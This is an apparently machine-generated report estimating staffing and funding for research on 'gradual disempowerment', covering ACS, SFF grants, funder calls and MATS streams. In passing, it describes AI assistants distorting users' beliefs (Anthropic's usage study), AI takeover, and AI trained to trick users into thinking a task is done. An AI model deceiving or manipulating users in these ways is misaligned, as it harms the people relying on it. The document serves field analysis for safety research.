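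The fellowship's title was new, but the work may have been less so. The field appeared in the advertisement's summary as "macrostrategy", the study of the large choices that shape humanity's long-term future, and the term "gradual disempowerment" appeared only in the fuller description. In a reply to a reader the next day, Kulveit treated the two as one line of work. Macrostrategy was also part of his job at Oxford. The fellowship would still add a researcher to the field if it went to someone from another one, but a fellow who already studied macrostrategy might continue much the same work under a new title.

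Kulveit thought ACS's questions were among the most important, tractable and neglected, and he offered recruits flexibility, a good network and freedom to speak publicly. He also said the group was better at forecasting than typical superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. He gave limited evidence for this, since ACS doesn't spend much time producing forecasts for outsiders. He said the group's academic papers would give recruits something to fall back on if they later wanted a more conventional career.

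However, he warned that the job involved a lot of travel and had no regular hours, nice office or manager giving instructions. He added that some topics were psychologically hard to work on, and some gave researchers little feedback on whether they were right. The lack of feedback is especially serious for gradual disempowerment research. A machine learning researcher can run an experiment and see whether it works, but a historian hired to study how states lose their need for citizens may wait decades to learn whether the analysis was any good. Funders also find it harder to judge whether their money was well spent.

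It isn't clear whether ACS filled the fellowship, so the post doesn't count yet. The group's size in 2026 is also unclear. The CTS page lists six names, but it may be older than the advertisement and doesn't give job titles. Kulveit described ACS as a small team in which people generally knew what their colleagues were doing, which could mean six people or a dozen.

The group's first recruitment drive is a reason for caution about predicting its size from its vacancies, since a prediction made that way in 2022 would probably have been too high. That year, ACS looked for postdocs, pre-doctoral researchers, fellows, research engineers, technical writers, students and a project manager. It described itself as fully funded, with the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its backers. Three years later, the CTS page named six contributors, including both founders and Ammann, who had helped before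 the group opened formal hiring. Some recruits may have left by then, and others may have worked for the nonprofit without appearing on the page.

The cost is also hard to estimate because the ranges of pay and contract length are wide. One fellow's salary would total $80,000 for one year at the bottom of the range and $600,000 for two years at the top. If ACS filled one post of each kind, salaries would total between $240,000 and $1.8 million over the length of the contracts, before travel and overheads. A fellow who started a one-year contract on 1 February 2026 would have had only two months left at the end of November, so a confirmed hire may not mean a lasting increase in staff.

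### Duvenaud in Toronto and the study with Anthropic

David Duvenaud is a professor of computer science at the University of Toronto and formerly led a team at the AI company Anthropic, according to the introduction to his interview with Robert Wiblin for 80,000 Hours, recorded in August 2025. Gradual disempowerment has been one of his main public subjects since the paper came out. He was already a professor, so he did not need a new post to work on it. Any increase in research effort comes from the time he moved from other research and any students or staff he took on for the subject.

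The University of Toronto also employs Morgan MacInnes, who gave a talk in Vancouver on a closely related subject, competition between states. That doesn't make MacInnes a member of a gradual disempowerment group, since two researchers at the same university may have little to do with each other. Listing the university among the field's organisations is therefore almost no guide to how many of its staff work in the field.

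Some of Duvenaud's work also involves Anthropic. He and Raymond Douglas, his co-author on the Kulveit paper, wrote *Who's in Charge?* (2026) with Sharma and McCain. They searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude for signs of what they call situational disempowerment, in which an AI assistant distorts a person's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Anthropic's *Disempowerment patterns in real-world AI usage* (2026) attributes the same study to the company's Alignment team.

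It is debatable whether that work counts as gradual disempowerment research. *Who's in Charge?* explicitly connects its subject to the Kulveit argument. If teams of people and AI produce work that doesn't reflect human values, and still outcompete people working alone, then less and less of the economy and culture may reflect those values. But the study is about individual users, and it describes the Kulveit scenario as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what it examines. Anthropic's web page lists topics such as sycophancy and wellbeing, but doesn't mention gradual disempowerment in the topics or the one-sentence description.

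The study doesn't measure people's influence over institutions, so a strict reading of the counting rule would exclude it. A more generous reading would include it as closely related, since measuring human influence is the first item on the Kulveit research agenda. Either way, the relevant staff figure is the time people spent on this project, because Anthropic's Alignment team does many other things and its full headcount would be far too high. A search for research groups devoted to gradual disempowerment could easily miss work like this at a large AI company.

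### Organisations with overlapping subjects

Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how society should prepare for very advanced AI, appears on several lists of organisations in the field. Its researcher Tom Davidson published notes explicitly on the gradual disempowerment argument in 2025, but Forethought is at least as interested in power concentration. The number of its staff who work on gradual disempowerment is therefore above zero but below its total headcount.

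The Windfall Trust works on a narrower set of questions, including job losses and basic income, which Anna Yelizarova spoke about at the workshops. Research on how people would keep an income and some economic power after losing their jobs is closely related to gradual disempowerment. Planning emergency payments for these people would be ordinary economic policy unless it also addressed their loss of influence.

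Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine founded the company Workshop Labs in 2025, after writing about the intelligence curse. The company set out to address the danger their essays describe by developing AI that individuals control, so that people would keep some economic value. But most software engineers at such a company build products and don't study how institutions lose their reasons to serve people. Counting them as researchers on gradual disempowerment would make it hard to exclude engineers at other companies that promise to empower workers.

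The Meaning Alignment Institute works on making AI, markets and other institutions serve what people find meaningful, which is close to ecosystem alignment. The institute is older than the Kulveit paper, so its existence isn't evidence of new interest. A project on how markets drift away from human values would be closely related work, while one on teaching values to a single AI model would be general AI safety.

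*A gradual disempowerment reading list* (Collins, 2026), compiled in May 2026, includes four organisations that were working on the risk "or at least noting" it. Among them are ACS and the AI Objectives Institute. Collins reported that gradual disempowerment was one of several streams of work at the institute and that its team included a co-author of the paper.

For the other two, the Center for AI Safety and Secure AI Future, Collins quoted passages about "human enfeeblement", the worry that people will depend on AI for so much that they give up control. Those passages show that both organisations recognise a similar danger, but not that anyone there works on it. Collins's wording allows for this, but copying his four names into a table of research groups would lose that qualification.

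Collins and 80,000 Hours each list four organisations working on gradual disempowerment, and only ACS is on both lists. The small overlap could mean that the work is widely scattered, but it may also reflect the lists' different purposes, since 80,000 Hours wanted to help people find jobs and Collins wanted to help them find things to read.

### The same people on several lists

The Kulveit paper makes the field look larger than it is, because its six authors work for at least four organisations. Collins lists ACS partly because two of them belong to it, and the AI Objectives Institute partly because of one. Duvenaud is at the University of Toronto, and Deger Turan is at Metaculus.

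Some people also appear in several roles. Kulveit leads ACS, co-organised workshops and sits on a journal's editorial board. He is also named in the *Shallow review* estimate for *Aligning what?*, so adding ACS's staff to that estimate would count him twice. Douglas co-wrote both the original paper and the study with Anthropic, and helped organise the Vancouver and San Diego workshops. Counting by activity would include him four times, although he is at most one full-time equivalent.

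Removing duplicate names corrects the headcount but doesn't measure working time. Suppose a researcher has half-time posts at a university and a nonprofit, and spends half of each on gradual disempowerment. Both employers may list her, so adding their staff pages together counts her twice. Removing the duplicate counts her once, but she supplies only 0.5 full-time equivalents. If she then moves to the nonprofit full-time and still spends half her time on gradual disempowerment, the nonprofit can truthfully announce an expansion even though the total amount of work on the topic hasn't changed.

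## The funders and their calls for proposals

By mid-September 2025, about five weeks before ACS advertised its new posts, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had recommended a $706,000 grant for the group, eleven times the amount it had recommended in 2024. SFF runs grant rounds for Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped build Skype and later became one of the main donors to AI safety. The fund publishes most of its evaluators' names, how much each set of evaluators recommended and which sums are conditional. Few funders publish this much, so the 2025 round is the best case for judging how much a grant to a group like ACS reflects interest in gradual disempowerment.

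### How SFF turns estimates into grants

Twelve evaluators, called Recommenders, took part in the round, according to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025). They normally considered an application only if the applicant had already won a Speculation Grant, an advance that a separate group of trusted individuals can approve. If the Recommenders later settle on a larger sum, SFF deducts the advance from it. The $706,000 for ACS already includes its $30,000 advance from 2025.

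Each Recommender gives every application a marginal utility function, which is an estimate of how much good the next dollar would do at each grant size. The estimates usually fall as the grant grows. A group's first $100,000 might pay for a researcher it badly needs, and its fifth $100,000 for something it could manage without.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) explained the next step most clearly in an earlier round. An algorithm lets the Recommenders take turns distributing money, and each turn's money goes wherever that Recommender's estimates are highest. The Recommenders then discuss the results, vote on which disagreements to take up first, and revise their numbers. Tallinn sets similar functions for the Recommenders to express how much he values letting each one direct more money. He can also adjust the final amounts. Since 2024 the process has included a simulated evaluator,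 the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which averages everyone's estimates with equal weight.

A low figure from one set of evaluators can mean that they thought the applicant already had enough money. For example, suppose two evaluators, Anna and Ben, each have $50,000 to allocate. Anna goes first and gives hers to group X. Ben values X's first $50,000 at 9 points, its second $50,000 at 2, and group Y's first $50,000 at 6. Since X already has its first $50,000, he funds Y. The published table would then show $50,000 for X from Anna and nothing from Ben, although X was also Ben's first choice.

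The process also favours applications that excite at least one Recommender over applications that all of them quite like. A large grant may therefore reflect the enthusiasm of one or two people, and SFF warns readers not to treat its recommendations as the group's average opinion.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) divides its Recommenders into three tracks. In 2025, six served on the Main Track, three on the Freedom Track and three on the Fairness Track. In its call for 2026, SFF describes the Freedom Track as a search for ways to avoid concentrations of authority and to use AI to strengthen human freedom. The Fairness Track is about how AI can "empower the disempowered". That phrase refers to sharing the benefits of AI with people who have little wealth or power today, whereas gradual disempowerment would affect nearly everyone, including people who are now powerful.

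Applicants could flag their applications for the Freedom or Fairness Track, but Recommenders on every track could evaluate all eligible applications. In 2025, the Freedom Track's Recommenders directed $13.99 million, compared with an advance estimate of $2–4 million. Applications flagged for freedom received only $11.82 million from all tracks combined, so at least $2.17 million of the Freedom Track's money must have gone to applications that weren't flagged for freedom. SFF considers the division by track less meaningful for that year.

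### Matching pledges

SFF introduced matching pledges in 2025. A group that receives one chooses the deadline and the matching rate, from 25 cents to $4 for each dollar it raises from other donors. These pledges made up $9.71 million of the $34.33 million that SFF recommended, or 28%.

The matching rate determines how much an organisation must raise from other donors to claim its pledge. GovAI, the AI policy centre where Liam Patell works, had a pledge of $696,000 at 25 cents for each dollar raised, so it needed about $2.8 million to claim the full amount. The Flourishing Future Foundation had chosen a rate of three dollars to one, so it needed only $90,000 to claim $270,000. The pledges were therefore not equally likely to be paid, and a simple total would be misleading.

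SFF's algorithm also raised the evaluations of applicants who accepted matching pledges, to account for the outside money they would have to find. A group that chose matching may therefore have received a larger recommendation than it would have for an unconditional grant. SFF gave no such boost in 2024, so comparing the two years makes 2025 look somewhat better than it should.

### The ACS grant

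SFF recommended $706,000 for general support of ACS, including a matching pledge of $306,000. The pledge added $1.50 for each dollar other donors gave by 31 December 2025, so ACS needed $204,000 in outside donations to claim all of it.

SFF recommended $706,000 for ACS, of which $400,000 had no matching condition. If ACS raised $100,000 from other donors, the match would add $150,000 and bring Tallinn's contribution to $550,000. If it raised $204,000 or more, it would receive the full $706,000, for a total of at least $910,000 including the other donations. The amount ACS raised isn't public. SFF notes that some recommendations may never become grants if they prove too difficult or slow for Tallinn to finalise.

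Even the $400,000 is a substantial sum for a group with six known contributors. Before travel and overheads, it would cover a year's salary for five people at the bottom of the range ACS advertised that October, or for one person at the top with $100,000 left over. The grant may have helped pay for the recruitment, which began soon afterwards, but ACS could equally have needed much of it for existing staff.

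Nearly all of the recommendation, $689,000, came from the Freedom Track. The Main Track contributed $17,000, and the Fairness Track and the Synthetic Mean Recommender contributed nothing. The Freedom Track's evaluators may have wanted to fund ACS's AI safety work in general rather than its research on gradual disempowerment in particular, although a world in which people no longer influence their governments is plainly bad for freedom. The same evaluators recommended $1,561,000 for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is best known for warning about AI takeover, and two of the three roles ACS advertised in October were mainly about the psychology of AI systems.

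SFF describes the grant only as general support, so how much of it funds gradual disempowerment research depends on how ACS's staff spend their time.

### Whether the money was new

SFF had supported ACS before the Kulveit paper existed. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $64,000 for the group, with $52,000 from the Synthetic Mean Recommender and $12,000 from the Freedom Track. In the second half of 2023, the grants recommended for ACS totaled $243,500. Only $12,000 of that came through SFF's own process. The rest came through Lightspeed Grants, a parallel process that had other evaluators but again had Tallinn as its largest funder. A separate Lightspeed entry, "Acs Base Rate Forecast", adds $27,000 if it belongs to the same group.

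| Round | Recommended for ACS | Recommended in the whole round | ACS's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023, with Lightspeed Grants | $243,500 | $18.78 million | 1.3% |
| 2024 | $64,000 | $19.01 million | 0.3% |
| 2025 | $706,000 | $34.33 million | 2.1% |

The 2025 figure is eleven times that of 2024 but less than three times that of late 2023. Without the matching pledge, the increase since late 2023 is 64%. The round as a whole also grew. If ACS had kept its 2023 share of the total, it would have received about $445,000 in 2025, more than the unconditional part of its grant.

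The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to distribute $34.92 million from its 2025 round, less than it distributed in 2023. Its *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists totals of $21 million and $21.29 million for that year's two rounds. ACS may also have received money in the first of those rounds, which would make the rise since 2023 even smaller.

Some of the increase is probably additional money for ACS, since $400,000 is well above either earlier figure. It is less clear that the paper caused the increase. The paper made the group better known among the people who evaluate such grants, and it came out a few months before the recommendations. But the Recommenders had also changed, the matching scheme was new and the round was much larger, and any of these could have raised ACS's grant without the paper.

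ACS's money goes to Epistea, a Czech nonprofit that also receives grants for other projects. In 2024 these included $505,000 for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. SFF's total recommendations for Epistea rose 12%, from $774,000 in 2024 to $864,000 in 2025, but the totals don't reflect the jump in ACS's own funding. The group's name also varies, from Alignment *of* Complex Systems in 2024 to Alignment *in* Complex Systems in 2025.

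### Grants to organisations with overlapping subjects

Four other organisations near the subject appear in SFF's lists for 2024 or 2025, all with general support.

| Organisation | 2024 | 2025 | Main source of the 2025 sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACS | $64,000 | $706,000 | Freedom Track |
| Metaculus | Not listed | $750,000 | Main Track |
| Meaning Alignment Institute | $145,000 | $149,000 | Fairness Track |
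| Forethought | Not listed | $103,000 | Main Track |
| AI Objectives Institute | $538,000 | Not listed | None |

Metaculus received the largest recommendation of the five in 2025. Its head, Deger Turan, co-wrote the Kulveit paper, but its users make forecasts on many subjects, from elections to epidemics. The grant would count as funding for gradual disempowerment research only to the extent that it paid for forecasts or research on that subject, and SFF does not indicate that it did.

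The Meaning Alignment Institute's funding from SFF barely changed between 2024 and 2025, though different evaluators took the lead in supporting it. All of its 2024 recommendation came from the Freedom Track, and most of its 2025 recommendation came from the Fairness Track. Any interest in the Kulveit paper did not noticeably increase the institute's funding from Tallinn.

Forethought's $103,000 from SFF is small for an organisation that several lists treat as central to the field. But SFF is only one source of funds, and some organisations ask it for little because they have larger donors.

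Counting only the organisations that gained would exaggerate the growth in funding for gradual disempowerment research. Collins reported in 2026 that the subject was one of the AI Objectives Institute's streams of work, but the institute had $538,000 in SFF's 2024 list and is absent from the 2025 one. ACS and the institute together had $602,000 in 2024 and $706,000 in 2025, an increase of 17%. The institute's absence doesn't prove that the evaluators rejected it, because it may not have applied, and SFF lists most, but not all, of its recommendations.

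Two other entries in the 2025 list are easy to misread. The University of Toronto, where David Duvenaud works, is listed for $101,000, about half of it a matching pledge, but the money is for a language-technology group that works on AI safety. Rethink Priorities, which 80,000 Hours includes among places to work on gradual disempowerment, is listed as receiving about $1.09 million, but only $194,000 of that is for its own teams. The rest is for two other organisations whose grants it receives.

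Almost all of this money is for AI safety, broadly defined. In *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*, JuanGarcia (2025) assigned about $29 million of the round to AI and $2.5 million to biosecurity. The breakdown has no separate category for gradual disempowerment, so the AI total is only an upper limit on the round's funding for it.

### Evaluators with an interest in the subject

Some of SFF's Recommenders had connections to gradual disempowerment research. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who served on the Fairness Track in 2025, had written about catastrophes that build up gradually and was on the programme of the San Diego workshop that December. Zvi Mowshowitz served on the Freedom Track in 2024 and 2025, and discussed the Kulveit paper at length on his blog in February 2025. Turan served on the Main Track in 2024, before the paper came out.

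Their presence doesn't explain ACS's grants. The Fairness Track recommended nothing for ACS in 2025, and neither did the Main Track in 2024. SFF publishes one figure per track, and the algorithm accounts for what others have already given, so Kasirzadeh's and Turan's opinions of the group can't be inferred from those zeros. Mowshowitz's opinion can't be inferred from the Freedom Track's $689,000 either, since he was one of three Recommenders on that track, and one of the others chose to remain anonymous.

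SFF's support for ACS is weaker evidence of outside interest in the argument than a grant from people who had never come across it would be, because SFF's evaluators and the people they evaluate belong to a fairly small community in which the same people appear as authors, speakers and grant advisers.

### SFF's 2026 rounds

SFF planned to distribute $20–40 million in 2026. It set aside $10–20 million for the Main Track and $2–4 million each for the Freedom and Fairness Tracks, with a deadline of 22 April. It expected to announce the results in September and pay the grants by the end of the year. No list of recommendations had been found by early December, although SFF may have published one, so it is unclear whether ACS kept its 2025 level of funding or fell back towards its lower 2024 level.

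SFF also planned three smaller rounds of $2–4 million each, on climate change, animal welfare and "human self-enhancement and empowerment". The last round's organisers fear that AI could replace the human species, a worry close to the Kulveit argument, and hope that people with enhanced intelligence could keep pace with it economically. The Foresight Institute's *AI Safety Grant RFP* (2025), a request for proposals worth $4.5–5.5 million a year, included a similar area on brain technology that would let people "integrate with or compete against AGI".

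Work on human enhancement proposes a remedy for people being outcompeted, but that alone doesn't make it closely related to gradual disempowerment research. Someone developing a brain implant isn't studying why institutions would stop serving people who don't have one. A philosopher funded by the SFF round to study whether enhancement would preserve people's bargaining power might qualify. Most of the round's money seems likely to go to technical research, so the round's title is a poor guide to how much of the money should count as closely related funding.

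### A call that covered the subject before it had a name

Among the other funders, the Future of Life Institute came closest to asking for research on gradual disempowerment. Its call, *How to mitigate AI-driven power concentration*, offered up to $4 million for projects lasting up to three years. It had two review dates, 30 July and 31 October 2024, so it closed about three months before the Kulveit paper came out.

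The call describes much of the same danger as gradual disempowerment, though it never uses the term. It warns that AI could make most people economically irrelevant and politically powerless, and that in one scenario no human would be in charge. The suggested topics include redistribution and "agency in a world of unvalued labour", AI assistants loyal to individuals, and new ways of finding out what the public wants. Another topic is how to align "economic, sociocultural and governance forces", nearly the same three parts of society that Kulveit and colleagues examined a few months later.

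The institute made 13 awards. It had expected projects to cost $100,000–500,000 each, which would put the total between $1.3 million and the $4 million limit. The funded projects are less closely related to gradual disempowerment than the call's wording suggests. They include journalism about the political influence of AI companies, a system for paying the owners of data that AI companies use, and a plan to commission research on safeguards that are hard to remove from freely downloadable models.

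Two projects come closer to gradual disempowerment. One is an index of how AI helps governments of all kinds become more authoritarian. It would be closely related if it measured how automation frees rulers from depending on their citizens, but not if it only recorded the spread of surveillance. The other, by Formation Research, estimates the chances that AI will lock a society into a fixed structure of power for a long time. Such lock-in might be the end of the process in the Kulveit argument, though it could also result from a coup.

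Counting the whole $4 million as closely related work would therefore overstate the total. The institute wrote the call before the paper, so none of the funding can be a response to it. Some projects will have spent their money in 2025, because the institute allowed multi-year work and paid for it in annual instalments, and a table of spending by year could make this look like new interest. The institute does not appear to have issued a follow-up call devoted to gradual disempowerment in 2025, though a call with an unfamiliar title would be easy to miss.

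### Calls that overlapped with it

The Cooperative AI Foundation funds research on how AI systems and people can work together when their goals differ. Its 2025 call for proposals closed on 18 January, about ten days before the Kulveit paper appeared, so it is unlikely to have mentioned gradual disempowerment by name. Caltech's *Cooperative AI Research Grants 2025*, a notice for the university's researchers, lists the eight areas the foundation wanted to support, including collusion between AI systems, the security of groups of AI agents, and the monitoring of changing networks of agents.

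The area of the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Research Grants 2025* most relevant to gradual disempowerment is "AI for Facilitating Human Cooperation". One example it gives of beneficial work is a tool for collective decisions that could reach whole populations and deepen democratic participation. Kulveit and colleagues recommended a similar approach to strengthening human control. A project on such a tool could qualify as closely related if it dealt with how much say people keep over institutions. The foundation gave highest priority to two other areas, which concerned AI systems' ability and inclination to cooperate.

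The foundation set no upper limit on grants, and earlier awards had ranged from £10,000 to £385,000, with a median of about £150,000. Early-career researchers could apply for up to £100,000 over a year. By July 2025, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2025) had published five recent awards and had yet to publish four more from that year. One of the five, for $213,707, went to a Harvard project on helping human negotiators in humanitarian crises. Another funded research at Uppsala University on measuring AI systems' capacity for coercion. Both subjects are relevant to human agency, but none of the five projects is about people losing influence because AI has replaced them.

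In June 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation opened a much larger call with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind and the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* (2026) offers up to $1 million per project for research on large numbers of AI agents with different owners. The funders argue that making individual models safe isn't enough, a premise that resembles ecosystem alignment. ACS had been interested in the same problem since 2022.

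The call's research areas are about detecting and controlling dangerous behaviour in populations of AI agents. A crash caused by thousands of trading agents would fall within the call even if people kept all their political power. It would be hard to fit in a project on how a population could gradually lose its bargaining power while every agent behaved as intended. The call is mainly for general AI safety research, although individual projects on virtual markets could come close to the economic part of the Kulveit argument. The foundation expected to announce the awards in autumn 2026, too late to have paid for any work in 2025.

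### Calls that left it out

The Alignment Project, launched by the UK's AI Security Institute, was the largest new public programme of the year. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* (2025), it opened on 30 July 2025 and closed to applicants on 10 September. Its funding began at over £15 million and later grew to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that 60 of more than 800 applications succeeded.

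This call came six months after the Kulveit paper, so the AI Security Institute had time to include gradual disempowerment, but it chose a different subject. Its *Our priority research areas* covers how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions they may attempt, and how to design systems that don't attempt them. Both questions are about misaligned AI, whereas the Kulveit argument applies even to AI systems that follow instructions.

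The institute funded economists as well as computer scientists. One award went to a team led by Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who study how rules and incentives shape behaviour. They plan to apply this work to AI, including the institutions that surround it once companies put it to use. The purpose is to align and control AI systems, so by its description the project is general AI safety research rather than post-AGI economics, even though economists lead it.

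Researchers can have received little of the programme's money in 2025, because the institute planned to make its decisions in November and pay monthly in arrears as projects met their milestones. It expected to open a second round in summer 2026.

The institute's systemic safety grants look like a better match, because they concern how AI affects the institutions and infrastructure that people depend on. They opened in October 2024, so their original budget wasn't a response to the paper. A systemic safety project on keeping people in charge of public services might qualify as closely related, while one on preventing AI-related failures in a power grid would not. The institute's Challenge Fund opened on 5 March 2025 (AI Security Institute, 2025). It too paid monthly in arrears, so the value of its awards would overstate what researchers had received by the end of the year.

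Coefficient Giving had the largest budget. It expected to spend roughly $40 million over five months through a general AI safety call that closed on 15 April 2025. It wanted proposals that would improve people's understanding and control of AI, and it was open to funding anything from small computing expenses to new research organisations. Even 1% of the budget would have been comparable to the unconditional part of ACS's grant, so a few projects on gradual disempowerment could change the field's total funding, but the call gives no reason to assume there were any.

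Another of its calls, on AI governance, does contain the word "disempowerment". In the copy on Granted AI, a database of funding opportunities, the risks include the "permanent disempowerment or extinction of humanity by misaligned AI", which describes AI takeover. An applicant might have fitted gradual disempowerment into one of the call's six subject areas, but the quoted risk doesn't cover it. A search for that word alone would wrongly classify this call as labelled work.

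EA Funds, which pools donations and distributes them as grants, has a Transformative AI Fund, but it dates from 2026 and so isn't evidence of funding in 2025. The fund's name covers every large effect that AI might have, so only its individual grants could show whether it supports research on gradual disempowerment.

| Call | Money announced | Deadline | Treatment of gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
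| Future of Life Institute, power concentration | Up to $4 million | 31 October 2024 | Covers it under another name |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, 2025 grants | No total given | 18 January 2025 | Overlaps in one of eight areas |
| Coefficient Giving, understanding and control of AI | About $40 million | 15 April 2025 | Doesn't name it in the call's stated aim |
| AI Security Institute, Alignment Project | £27 million after later additions | 10 September 2025 | Leaves it out |
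| SFF, three main tracks in 2026 | $14–28 million | 22 April 2026 | Overlaps through the Freedom Track |
| Cooperative AI Foundation, multi-agent safety | Up to $10 million | 9 August 2026 | Mostly leaves it out |

### No dedicated call in 2025

No funder appears to have issued a call devoted to gradual disempowerment in 2025. This is more certain for large public calls than for small or private ones. A donor who emailed a few researchers to offer support would leave little public record, as would a foundation that added the subject to an existing programme without changing its title.

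Timing partly explains the absence. Funders often need months to agree on a budget, write a call and find reviewers, so a paper published at the end of January was unlikely to influence calls that closed in the spring. Timing is a weaker explanation for the Alignment Project, and weaker still for the Cooperative AI Foundation's call of June 2026, which came after the subject had already led to three workshops and a job title.

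Researchers could still get funding without dedicated calls. ACS obtained its SFF recommendation through an open application process that had no list of approved topics and let the group decide how to spend the grant. For a small group with several lines of research, such general support may be more useful than a call that ties all the money to one project. It also makes funding for gradual disempowerment research much harder to trace, because a donor can pay for a year's work on the subject without mentioning it.

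## Fellowships, mentoring programmes and open project lists

In early 2025, gradual disempowerment had only just received its name and hardly anyone had trained to study it, so any new research funding depended on finding people who could learn the subject. Over the next two years, newcomers could pick a project from a public list, apply for a full-time fellowship at MATS or join SPAR, a part-time remote programme.

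### Douglas's list of projects

A few months after the Kulveit paper appeared, co-author Raymond Douglas published a list of the research he would do if he had far more time. Much of the interest in the paper had been about solutions, and he and his colleagues were still preparing more formal work. In the meantime, he sketched a dozen rough topics, favouring breadth over depth.

The project Douglas most wished he could take on himself was a set of indicators of human influence. This would involve deciding what to measure, forecasting how the figures might change and allowing for important things that are hard to measure. The indicators would also need to make sense to governments, which may themselves gain from reducing their citizens' influence. A government could also meet a target while people's real influence fell. For example, it could keep a promise to hold wages above half of national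 income by paying people to do pointless jobs. Douglas thought that red tape could not prevent gradual disempowerment in the long term but was crucial in the short term, and that good rules depended on finding clear and workable barriers.

Another project concerns property rights, legal rights and other foundations of society. Some people reject the Kulveit argument because they expect these foundations to last and preserve human influence. Douglas expected them to fail by default, and complained that many attempts to model the future take them as given. He wanted someone to study when they have broken down in the past, why they are as stable as they are now, and what it would look like for AI systems to have such rights in law or in practice. Answers would help test the hope that property rights will survive, which Duvenaud called half of the best available plan.

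Douglas also wanted someone to work out how gradual disempowerment would interact with other dangers from AI. The argument is easiest to explain if every other AI problem is held fixed, but in reality they would all develop at once. For example, he said, a government that brought AI development into a single national laboratory would probably ease the race between companies and lower the risk of misaligned AI, but it might also make a coup easier, leave the rest of society less prepared and leave citizens with less power against the state.

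A more technical project is to build benchmarks that score how well people and AI systems work together. Developers try to improve their benchmark scores, so these benchmarks might encourage them to build AI that complements people instead of replacing them. One obstacle is that the benchmarks need human users, which makes them expensive to run. Another is that it is harder to train an AI to ask questions at the right moment than to train it to trick users into thinking it has done what they wanted.

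Douglas expected that a smart, motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of the projects in 10 to 20 hours. This seems plausible for an essay on one historical case or a first list of indicators. It can't apply to the most theoretical project, the theory of agents made of other agents that ACS set out to find in 2022. Douglas's best guess was that solving it would have to wait for aligned AI systems close to AGI.

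Douglas promised comments to the first ten people who sent him a page or less about their plan or progress. Ten people working 20 hours each would have supplied 200 hours, a tenth of a 2,000-hour working year. The number who accepted isn't public. The only comment on the list on the Effective Altruism Forum was an automated summary, but this is weak evidence that nobody responded, because Douglas had asked people to message him on LessWrong.

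### MATS

MATS is a nonprofit that pays fellows to do full-time AI safety research under experienced mentors, mostly in Berkeley and London. It divides each cohort into streams, where one or more mentors supervise fellows' research on a stated subject.

The summer 2025 cohort had 98 fellows and 57 mentors, according to MATS (2025). One of its eight projects on governance and strategy was Gideon Futerman's "Unplanned Handover", supervised by David Krueger, a co-author of the Kulveit paper. Futerman explored how people could permanently lose power while still being able to shut AI systems down. For example, a company might be able to turn its AI off but depend on it too heavily to do so. He thought the problem was hardest under strong competition but concerning even without it.

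Su Lee worked with Richard Ngo, a keynote speaker in Vancouver, on a mathematical theory of agency that would apply at any scale. The theory resembles the one Douglas wanted, but a project on how agents cooperate doesn't necessarily cover people losing influence, so it's safer to count it as general AI safety work.

MATS's summer 2026 cohort, which ran from June to August, was the largest up to then, with 120 fellows and 100 mentors. MATS offered each fellow a $15,000 stipend for the 12 weeks, a $12,000 computing budget, and housing, meals and travel. The next programme lasted ten weeks, from 28 September to 4 December, according to MATS's *Autumn 2026* page. MATS has raised the stipend to $6,400 a month for the cohort that runs from 19 January to 10 April 2027. Applications for that cohort closed in September 2026.

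MATS lists streams that clearly concern gradual disempowerment in its *Strategy and Forecasting* track, alongside the dates of its autumn 2026 programme. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who wrote about the intelligence curse and now work at the AI company Thinking Machines, lead the most relevant stream. MATS says the stream aims to find practical policies and technology to counter gradual disempowerment, especially its economic side, and lists three project areas.

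In one project, fellows would turn the intelligence curse into a model that people can check against events. Drago and Laine want "a METR graph for job loss", a reference to the evaluation group METR's best-known graph, which tracks the length of the tasks that AI can complete. The model would have to distinguish displacement, where workers lose one job and find another, from permanent replacement. It would also need political indicators, such as signs that automation is reducing people's bargaining power. Drago and Laine ask what evidence would show that automation is *not* the cause. Any such model needs this test, because wages and trust in democracy can fall for many other reasons.

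In another, fellows would look for policies that last longer than a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Drago and Laine are sceptical of cash payments in the long term because governments may have no incentive to keep making them. Their alternatives include a dividend from data centres and a guaranteed share of computing power for each person. They also suggest studying Norway's resilience, presumably because the country grew rich on oil without neglecting its citizens. But they ask whether any scheme can last once human labour no longer supports the social contract.

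The remaining project area aims to extend the "centaur period", in which teams of people and AI outperform AI alone. The term comes from chess, where such teams were once stronger than either partner. Fellows would identify the kinds of work where people are likely to remain useful longest, estimate how many people could do that work, and look for technology that helps. Drago and Laine also ask whether a longer centaur period would leave people with more power when it ends. This matters because a delay helps only if people use the time to secure their position.

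Each fellow meets each mentor for half an hour every week and has to produce something for them to comment on. Applicants need a strong background in economics, politics, history or AI forecasting. Technical experience with AI is welcome but not required, which makes the stream unusually open to people from outside machine learning.

Douglas and Duvenaud lead MATS's *Civilizational Alignment* stream in London. They want to extend theories of large-scale power to a world where machine minds can compete with people. One of these is public choice theory, which applies economic reasoning to voters, politicians and officials. One suggested project is to study how a kind of natural selection would work in politics if a state tied income or representation to individual minds. Suppose a country gave every legal person a vote and a monthly payment, and then recognised some AI systems as persons. Anyone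 who could copy those systems cheaply could multiply their votes and income, so people would try to manipulate the definition of a person. Other suggested projects are to map the possible good futures and to study what different actors can do to control the pace of AI development. The stream's description doesn't use the term "gradual disempowerment", although Douglas and Duvenaud both co-wrote the original paper.

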